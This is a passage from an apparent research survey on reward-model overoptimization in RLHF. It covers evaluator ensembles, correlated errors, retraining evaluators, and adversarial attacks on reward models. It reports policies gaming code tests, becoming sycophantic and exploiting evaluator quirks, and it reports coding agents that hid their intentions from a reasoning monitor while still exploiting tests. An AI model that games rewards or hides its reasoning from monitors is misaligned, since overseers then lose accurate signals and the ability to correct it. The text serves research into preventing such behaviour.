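Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether different seeds produce enough diversity. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries. People labeled the training data for the first two. The researchers measured the results with a larger T5 model trained on the same data.

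The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but optimization revealed their differences. When two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they didn't.

The evaluators' scores for the winning summaries also differed. When one evaluator picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.2 points above an average summary. The gain was 89% as large when scored by evaluators with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by evaluators with different pretraining. These percentages were almost the same when it picked the best of two, so between 2 and 64 draws the disagreement behaved like ordinary noise that wastes a constant fraction of the optimization. In reinforcement learning, however,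 agreement kept falling as the policy trained, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

An ensemble should therefore work better if its members are pretrained separately. On the Reddit task, when a single 3-billion-parameter evaluator chose from 64 sampled responses, its choices beat the starting policy's responses 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five evaluators with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. The table gives gold scores for reinforcement learning on the same task with three sizes of KL penalty.

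| Reward model size | Evaluator | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million | Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million | Mean of five pretraining seeds | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | Single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
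| 770 million | Mean of five pretraining seeds | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | Single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion | Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3 billion | Mean of five pretraining seeds | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

With 770-million-parameter models, the pretraining ensemble was still improving at a penalty where the other two evaluators had begun to decline. With the smallest models, every evaluator failed at the weakest penalty, and the ensembles only made the decline less steep. At the largest size, the two ensembles did equally well. A single 770-million-parameter model did far better than an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models, but this comparison may be biased toward the larger model because the gold evaluator is also a large T5 model.

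The gold evaluator probably made all of these results look better than they were. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, to compare the responses, they found more cases where stronger optimization made the policy worse.

### Exploits that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policies had picked up in reinforcement learning, and found five that the ensembles did not prevent:

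- The assistant began to answer in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format, whether labellers had preferred or rejected them, but about half of the trained policy's answers did.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that those summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries, which the policy had learned to keep factual, became very short.
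- They also left out numbers, since a summary without figures can't get a figure wrong.

Labellers had slightly preferred Reddit summaries that were longer and copied more text, and every reward model extended these preferences far beyond the range of the data. Lists are harder to explain, because preferred and rejected responses contained them equally often. They are also the weakest example of an error shared by all five members, since only three produced policies that used lists about half the time. A more cautious rule than the mean for combining scores might therefore have limited the use of lists.

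Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but poorly far from it. Once the policy's outputs no longer resemble the training data, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### How far the two papers disagree

Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both found that an ensemble nearly always did at least as well as a single reward model, and that some ensembles still overoptimized when the KL penalty was too weak. Their conclusions differ much more than their measurements. Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce it without eliminating it.

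The labels probably explain much of the remaining difference. Coste and colleagues used a reward model's labels and flipped some at random. Random flips push different members towards different mistakes, which an ensemble handles well. Human labels contain consistent biases, such as a preference for longer summaries, which all members learn. Eisenstein and colleagues also read the policies' outputs to look for recurring flaws, whereas Coste and colleagues relied mainly on gold scores. A learned gold evaluator may share the proxies' biases and so miss some of these flaws.

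For combining evaluators' scores, Coste and colleagues favoured two cautious rules, taking the minimum and penalising variance, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was at or near the top in most tests and the minimum was generally worse. The cautious rules seem to help most when the evaluators are small or their labels are noisy, since individual evaluators then make large errors of their own. On the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest models.

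### What correlated evaluators are worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors cost. Suppose each of J evaluators has an error with variance σ², and any two evaluators' errors have correlation r. The variance of the error in their mean is

σ² × (1/J + r × (J − 1)/J)

When r is positive, one can think of each error as a part that all evaluators share, with variance rσ², plus a part of its own. Averaging divides the variance of the separate parts by J and leaves the shared part untouched. For five evaluators with r = 0.5, the variance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 times σ². Independent evaluators would reach 0.6 with 1/0.6, or about 1.7, members, so these five are worth 1.7 independent ones. In general, J evaluators are worth

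J / (1 + (J − 1) × r)

which never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.5, no number of additional evaluators makes the ensemble worth more than two.

The optimizer then selects for whatever error remains. Let v be the variance of the error in the mean, and suppose that errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If best-of-n chooses among K candidates, the winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the K, so the expected overstatement is at most

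√(2 × v × log K)

The selected candidate is worse than the best available one by at most twice this. To be selected, it must have an error more favourable than the best candidate's by at least their difference in quality, so that difference cannot exceed the gap between the highest and lowest errors.

The bound depends on the product of v and log K, so an ensemble equivalent to m independent evaluators has the same bound for K^m candidates as a single evaluator has for K. The table starts from a single evaluator and 100 candidates.

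| Correlation r | Worth of five evaluators | Greatest worth of any number | Candidates for five evaluators at the same bound | Candidates for any number at the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | no limit | 10 billion | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 360,000 | 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 240 | 320 |

Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 therefore allow a search about 22 times as large, and an unlimited number of similar evaluators allows one 100 times as large. These figures are ratios between upper limits and don't predict quality, and real errors may have heavier tails than assumed.

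### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Disagreement among the members is an attractive warning signal because it requires no labels. Under the same assumptions, the average variance among the members' scores for one output is

σ² × (1 − r) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement among an ensemble's members falls as r, the correlation between their errors, rises. If each of five evaluators has error variance σ² and r = 0.5, their disagreement is 0.4σ² and the error variance of their mean is 0.6σ². At r = 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08σ² while the error variance of the mean rises to 0.92σ². Members can therefore agree more closely simply because they share more of their errors.

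Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose all five evaluators give lists two extra points. Lists may really be that much better, or all five may overrate them. The scores are identical either way, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases. The general proof adds an arbitrary function to the true quality of each output and subtracts the same function from every evaluator's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires an outside reference or an assumption about the form of the errors.

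Stronger search does not make disagreement a better sign of error either. If the members' errors are normally distributed with equal variances and correlations, their disagreement is statistically independent of the mean's error. Best-of-n can then pick outputs with larger and larger errors, and the members will disagree about them no more than about ordinary outputs. In Coste and colleagues' runs the variance did grow, which suggests that a few members were making unusually large errors that the others did not share. That is when disagreement is useful, either as a penalty or as a way to find attacks on an evaluator.

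Research on world models, which predict how a scene will change, provides a rough parallel. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), disagreement within an ensemble had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the actual error one step ahead on familiar data. The correlation fell to 0.22 after 15 steps, with each prediction built on the last.

When an imperfect outside reference overrates an output, every evaluator appears to underrate it, so noise in the reference looks exactly like an error the evaluators share. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors solve this, because the references' own noise averages out when the errors measured against one are multiplied by the errors measured against the other. But suitable pairs are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as references, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics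 answers and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Tests with real reward models and judges

Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models from three families on candidates from two small language models. With a sixth reward model as the reference, an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent evaluators. With 32 candidates, the ensemble reduced the amount by which the score overstated the winner's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The gap in quality between the winner and the best candidate shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. An ensemble can thus make the score more accurate without making the choice much better. Noise in the reference may have made the evaluators' errors look more shared than they were.

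A second test used school mathematics problems, where solutions can be checked by their answers. The language model was weak, and only 3% of its solutions were correct. For about 37% of the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 candidate solutions was correct. Selecting the candidate with the highest mean score across all five evaluators gave a correct solution for 10% of the problems. This was 2.8 percentage points better, on average, than using one evaluator alone (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Five other ways of choosing or combining evaluators, including the worst-case rule and a variance penalty, did not differ reliably from the mean.

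The researchers also derived a guarantee that doesn't assume normal tails, but with 80 pairs of solutions it was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

Language-model judges can make highly correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using questions with 100 human labels each. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on all three data sets, and established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

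Better judges seem to share more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*). Three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Mistakes in the test labels may explain part of the higher correlation, since accurate judges will all be marked wrong when a label is wrong.

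All of these correlations come from outputs that were not optimized against the panel. An optimizer tends to select outputs that the whole panel overrates, so shared errors should matter more after optimization. In the normal model with five evaluators and r = 0.5, the shared part makes up half the variance of any one evaluator's error but 83% of the error in the winning output.

### Cheaper and more diverse ensembles

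Running several reward models on every output takes a lot of compute. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, build the variety into one network instead. They make eight copies of its feed-forward layers, train them to specialize on different preferences, and merge them back into one set of weights, so the final model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. In reinforcement learning with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, versions that used four or six specialized copies at a time during training generally reached higher gold scores than WARM and four-member ensembles using the mean, the worst-case rule or the variance penalty. The gold score still declined after its peak, but it stayed well above that of a single ordinary reward model. These were weak evaluators, and the best version was right on only 58% to 61% of held-out comparisons.

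Other researchers look for panel members that differ more. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judge configurations on labels for online shopping and found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still beat every individual judge. Hossain and colleagues found no such benefit from mixing families on one of their data sets, but mixing levels of ability did help. Adding five small open judges to six frontier judges raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% without the other judges, so a more independent panel is not always more accurate.

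### Ensembles under long reinforcement learning

The bound for K candidates does not carry over easily to reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the evaluators' errors still average zero after each reaction. Training a policy can violate this condition by moving the policy to outputs where every evaluator's error is positive.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) analyzes the ideal policy under a KL penalty. If the ensemble members' errors average out to zero, the result of optimizing against n members approaches that of optimizing the true reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the members share a bias, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the ideal one for the biased score. The damage from a shared error grows exponentially with the error's size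 divided by the penalty. A flaw that all five members overrate by 10 points appears in 18% of outputs at b = 1, the same as with one evaluator.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran into this limit in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The reward was an evaluator's log-probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

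The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different model families. This is fairly cautious because a single evaluator that gives "Yes" a probability near zero pulls the whole reward down. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had found wording that most of the evaluators accepted. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator was shown the true answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it was shown just 1%. Those runs used a single evaluator, so a few known answers did more to prevent the collapse than three additional evaluators.

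## The case for retraining the evaluator as the policy changes

The known answers helped because they added information from outside the evaluators. Retraining adds such information throughout the run. Developers sample outputs from the current policy, get fresh labels for them and train the evaluator on those labels, so its training data changes as the policy's outputs change.

The earlier worked example shows why this could be very efficient. The original 100,000 training pairs contained about two outputs with the flaw. After optimization with a penalty of b = 1, the flaw appears in 18% of outputs. If developers label 1,000 new pairs of these outputs, about 295 will compare a flawed output with a sound one. They get about 150 times as many comparisons involving the flaw from a hundredth as many labels.

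### Early experiments with frozen rewards

The idea goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which made the approach in its title practical. The researchers trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People compared clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and the agent trained on the model's predictions. These steps ran at the same time, so the reward model kept learning from the agent's latest behaviour.

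The researchers also tried a version in which every comparison was between clips from the start of training, and it did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The early clips covered only some of the situations the agent would later reach, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward.

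A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested reward models that had received labels throughout a successful run. They froze each finished model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained alongside their reward models in any of the nine games, even though a finished model should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

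Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind while labels were still arriving. An annotator could mark down an exploit once it became common in the agent's behaviour. The annotator in these tests was a program that read the true game score, so its labels were more reliable than most human ones.

### An evaluator fitted to one training path

Those frozen models had already been retrained, and a new agent could still exploit them. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) examined how the first agent's training affects the resulting reward model. One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward mainly for running forward. They varied the first agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. They then froze the reward model and trained a second agent on it from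 a random start. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents per model.

Longer training improved the first agent but made the second one worse. After 8 million steps, most comparisons were between two good runs, whereas after 1 million they covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the second agent did worse because a new agent starts out moving almost at random and needs a reward model that can rank bad attempts, and the longer training had included few comparisons of that kind. They saw no significant effect in their smaller environments.

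An evaluator can thus be accurate in the states its own policy visited and still be a poor guide for another policy. McKinney and colleagues argue that a process like this has learned only a way to train one policy, not really a reward function. This fits the earlier comparison with persistent chains. Developers who replace a policy may therefore need new training data for its evaluator too.

In another environment, with two rooms, the reward model gave spurious high rewards in the room the first agent rarely visited. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse. With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor. The ensemble had barely changed the first agent's performance, so a developer who tested only that agent would have seen no reason to use one.

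### Four rounds with a language model

Developers usually retrain evaluators for language models in rounds. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, labellers choose the better one, and the developers train a reward model on the new labels, with or without the old ones. They then optimize the policy against that reward model and start again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator as the labeller. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

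In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, even when the reward model had trained only on the latest 1,000 labels. That model had no more labels than the first one, but it did better because its labels came from a policy that had already been optimized. This directly supports the central claim of this approach.

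Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Most of this advantage probably came from having more data, since the pool was four times as large as a single round's data, and a sample from all the rounds that was no larger than one round's data did only slightly better than the latest labels alone. Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from all rounds by averaging their scores or their weights. With the small reward models, this was not clearly better than using the latest one. With models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling the labels.

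The policy's starting point in each round also mattered, and restarting from the original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The long optimization had made its outputs less varied, which left further training few different outputs to learn from. Starting each round from a blend of the last policy and that policy's own starting point gave steady improvement on average but did not rescue the worst runs. Retraining the evaluator therefore does not repair a policy that has already exploited it. Restarting the policy solves this but discards whatever real progress it had made.

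The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimization remained in the fourth round under every design.

### Updates every few steps

A policy can learn many bad behaviors in 6,000 steps. Several methods from 2026 update the evaluator much more often, using feedback from models to avoid the cost of new human labels.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every training step. Retraining the whole model that often would be too slow, so they train only its scoring layer and a small added module, which reads the policy's internal activations for each token. The module combines these activations with the reward model's own representation of the response, and gives the activations more weight as training goes on. They hope the activations will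 help the evaluator keep up with changes in the policy.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark graded by a language model, from 28.4% to 34.5%. Replacing the activations with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the activations contained useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

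However, the method gets no new labels from outside. For each prompt, it treats the response that the reward model scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. If the reward model overrates lists, a list will often win, and the update will reinforce the mistake. The rise in accuracy suggests that the activations helped more than such errors hurt. But the held-out comparisons were ordinary ones, and a reward model can improve on those without becoming harder to exploit.

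Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model alone and add a changing list of penalties. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that scored above average and can add one penalty to the list. A smaller judge then checks every response against the list, and the policy receives

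reward model score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it any longer.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. The table gives scores on an outside benchmark for each task. The last column gives the average score across checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

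| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties prevented a late decline and also improved the best checkpoint. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but scores from another developer's judge showed a similar difference at the end of training (4.05 against 3.59).

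Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Someone comparing two replies would have little reason to object to "Okay". The habit is a fault only when it is repeated, so a model given 32 responses together can detect it, but not an evaluator given one response at a time.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model redesign the whole scoring procedure. The reward system is a small program made up of graded criteria, checklists, deductions for particular flaws and rules for combining them. Every five steps, a designer model examines recent responses and how they earned their scores, then proposes several changes. *EvoRS* rescores the same responses under each proposal and adopts the best one, or keeps the current version if none helps.

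Being able to change more than the criteria turned out to be important. If a policy starts inventing statistics, adding a criterion about evidence may lower its overall grade only a little, whereas a deduction for invented statistics can remove the incentive to invent them. Redesigning the evaluator can also help when a fixed scorer gives the improved policy's responses nearly the same score, so that the scores no longer show which responses are better.

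The next table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter policy on benchmarks for writing and role-play, averaged over three judges.

| Reward system | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed set of criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| The whole system changes | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| The final system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

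The gain is small on writing but substantial on role-play, where the fixed criteria left the policy slightly worse than before training. The last row resembles the frozen-reward experiments with Atari agents. The final system contained every repair from the full run, yet a policy trained on it from the start was no better at role-play than an untrained one. The result does not show whether the final system was poorly suited to policies early in training, as in HalfCheetah, or whether the new policy found new exploits that went unfixed because the system was no longer being updated.

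### Labelling costs

Human labels take time and money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, while computing cost about $25. Their labellers took three to five seconds per comparison. Labels from clinical psychologists, like those behind the counselling reward model, cost far more, and a long answer takes much longer to judge than a short clip.

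The rate of labeling can fall as training goes on. Christiano and colleagues made it inversely proportional to the number of steps already taken. Doubling the length of a run then always requires the same number of new labels, so a run eight times as long needs only three more such batches. This suits a policy that changes quickly at first and more slowly later. It is riskier if a new exploit emerges late in training, when few labels are coming in.

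Labels on current outputs are also an efficient way to correct exploits, but only once they have begun to spread. The penalty method accepts a new penalty only if the habit appears in sampled answers to at least two of 16 prompts. If responses are independent, a habit found in 10% of them has about an 84% chance of passing each check, but one found in 1% has only about a 4% chance. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent an exploit before the policy shows it. Looking for errors earlier requires a separate attacker.

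### Forgetting and repeating old exploits

Suppose an evaluator trains only on the latest labels. In the first round the policy exploits the evaluator by writing long responses, and the new labels correct this. The policy then moves on to flattery. By the third round its responses are back to normal length, so the latest labels contain little evidence against long ones, and the policy can exploit length again.

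Pooling the labels prevents this kind of cycle, but each round takes more computation than the last. Over four rounds, the evaluator trains on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and then 4,000 comparisons, for a total of 10,000 instead of the 4,000 needed without pooling. Pooling was still worthwhile in the four-round experiment. A list of penalties is more vulnerable to such cycles because it drops entries that no longer apply, although the language model can write a dropped penalty again if the habit returns.

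Training an evaluator against known exploits does not prevent new ones. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 comparisons targeting the habits they had found in the counselling run. Each comparison paired a high-scoring response that had none of those habits with a response that had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so training examples and trained a new reward model. The policy exploited that one too. Its benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and the habits it picked up were mostly different from the earlier ones. The two reward models had almost identical accuracy on test data, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so test accuracy did not indicate that the new model would be exploited.

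This is strong evidence against patching a reward model once and then freezing it. It is weaker evidence about continual retraining, because there was only one update and the new labels came from the list of known habits rather than from people judging the new policy's responses.

### When the evaluator and the policy share an error

The most serious objection is that retraining can make the evaluator and the policy agree while both are wrong. The loop settles once the evaluator's scores match its training labels on the policy's outputs, even if those labels are wrong.

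Suppose labellers rate lists two points too high and 8% of the starting policy's responses are lists. With a penalty of b = 1, the ideal policy makes each list exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely before rescaling. Lists then make up 39% of responses. The evaluator now reproduces the labellers' judgement exactly, so it will look accurate when checked against more labels from the same people. Retraining makes the evaluator match its labels more closely but does not correct any errors in the labels themselves.

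Updating the evaluator can be worse than freezing it if the policy can exploit the source of the labels. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* describes such a case, in which a reward model learns from an observed reward that already includes a bonus for misbehaviour.

One of the comparison runs in this 2026 paper used a frozen reward model, because a model that kept learning would have fitted the bonus. Freezing was enough when the early data already captured the true reward, but otherwise the agent exploited the frozen model and its performance collapsed.

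Comparisons can also miss a common flaw when both responses in a pair come from the current policy. A pair shows the flaw's effect only if exactly one response has it. If a share p of outputs has the flaw, the share of useful pairs is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/2 and falls toward zero as the flaw becomes universal. The table compares this method with pairing each new output with one from the starting policy, where the flaw is very rare.

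| Current outputs with the flaw | Useful pairs per 1,000, both outputs current | Useful pairs per 1,000, one current and one from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10 |
| 18% | 295 | 180 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 99% | 20 | 990 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 999 |

Once nearly every story contains "galactic", comparisons between new stories give the evaluator almost no information about the word. Developers can avoid this by retraining the evaluator before a habit becomes that common, or by including older outputs in the comparisons.

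Labels from models make a shared error more likely. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other without outside information can settle on common shortcuts. They cite an attempt to train one model as both, in which the model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator. They also describe an experiment on coding agents in which the reward included a monitor that read the agents' reasoning. The agents learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning while still exploiting the tests. Updating the evaluator can therefore train a policy to hide a fault rather than correct it.

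The best reply is to keep using some information that neither model produced, such as fresh human judgements, checkable answers or measured outcomes. A little may be enough, since known answers for 1% of problems nearly prevented the collapse in the mathematics experiment. Developers also need a test that the updates never use. Li and colleagues fixed their categories of reward hacking before comparing methods and hid them from the designer model. On writing, 6.5% of the final policy's outputs showed such hacking, compared with 7.7% before training and 10% to 15% under the four other methods. These results make a shared error less likely, though the test covers only the kinds of hacking the researchers thought of.

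### What would show that retraining converges

If retraining converged on a sound evaluator, developers could eventually stop retraining. They could freeze the last version and train a new policy on it for longer than any earlier one, and the policy's real quality would not peak and then fall. A convincing experiment would repeat this test after every round of retraining, with several starting policies and a measure of quality that supplied none of the evaluator's training labels. If retraining were converging, the drop from peak quality and the number of new exploits found in each round should both shrink towards zero.

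No experiment so far has shown that retraining eventually produces an evaluator that can be frozen and still withstand further optimization. Wolf and colleagues still measured some overoptimization after four rounds, which are too few to tell whether the remaining gap would close or level off. The counselling model still failed after one update, mostly because of new exploits. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained on the frozen final reward system scored five points lower on role-play than one trained while the system was still changing. On present evidence, developers who choose retraining have to keep doing it for as long as they keep optimizing.

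## The case for training the evaluator against deliberate attacks

Retraining on the policy's outputs corrects an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it. Some researchers try to find exploits before the policy does by running a strong optimizer, the attacker, against the evaluator while it is still in training. They collect the bad outputs that get high scores and train the evaluator to score them lower.

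An attacker's outputs don't have to be useful, so developers can let it search harder than any policy they would release. In the earlier worked example, halving the penalty raised the flaw's share of outputs from 18% to more than 99.9%. Developers can therefore train an attacker with the weaker penalty and collect plenty of examples of the flaw before a real policy learns it. The evaluator is then trained against a stronger optimizer than the one it is used with, which reverses the usual mismatch.

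Measuring an evaluator's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor substitute for deliberately searching for outputs that fool it. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) argues that such accuracy guarantees little once inputs move away from the training data, and cites work in which adding a single colon to an answer could earn it a high score from a language-model judge.

A high-scoring output may actually be good. Asking people to judge every one would be expensive, so the methods need another way to identify the bad ones.

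### An attacker rewarded for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model for this. Call the model under attack R1 and the second one R2, with both sets of scores rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker is a language model that learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward for a response is

R1 − λ × R2, if R1 is above T

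R1 − C, otherwise

T is R1's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, and C is a constant large enough to make the second line always worse. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 31 for a response that R1 scores at 1 and R2 at −3, but −18 for one that both models score at 2. So the attacker is rewarded mostly for finding responses that R2 rates as terrible, among those that R1 rates as better than average.

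One round of training then goes as follows:

1. Train the attacker, starting from an ordinary chat model.
2. Keep a response if R1 scores it above T and if R1 − λ × R2 is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary response that R1 scored above average, and label the ordinary response as the better of the two.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
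5. Attack the new model in the same way.

After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and the researchers stopped.

The labels depend on R2's low scores being accurate. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in a synthetic setting, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator and 8-billion-parameter versions of R1 and R2 that differed only in their random seeds. The gap between R1's and R2's scores had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score on the attacker's responses, but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. Disagreement is therefore a fairly good sign of a bad response when it is extreme, but almost useless when it is small.

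By a strict standard, an attack succeeded if R1 scored the response above average while the gold evaluator scored it about two standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on every test prompt. The success rate fell to 16% with λ set to 1, and to zero without the threshold T.

They also attacked three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators confirmed the error in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled pairs. The 27-billion model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model seldom worked on the others, which favors a method that depends on R2 not sharing R1's errors. However, a 405-billion-parameter Llama judge confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion model, which is also built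 on Llama. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the same responses can fool such judges.

### Longer training without a much higher peak

In the synthetic setting, policies trained against the repaired reward model reached a higher final gold score than those trained against an ordinary one, and they showed little overoptimization. The ordinary model's policies peaked after about 50 steps, but their best gold score was only slightly lower. In the real setting, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and had other models judge the policies on 128 held-out prompts. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. A simpler method, which adds comparisons with responses to unrelated prompts, was competitive but gave less stable training.

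The gain at the peak may be small partly because the attacker finds errors that an ordinary policy seldom reaches. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times as long as was best, and it still produced a successful attack by the strict standard on only 1.3% of test prompts. Most of its responses were decent but had quirks such as too much formatting, and teaching the evaluator to mark down gibberish does little to correct those quirks.

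In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on more ordinary exploits. These included sycophancy, measured by whether a policy drops a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. The table gives rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

| What the policy trained against | Sycophancy | Gaming of code tests |
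|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting policy) | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Reward model repaired by Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 36.4% |
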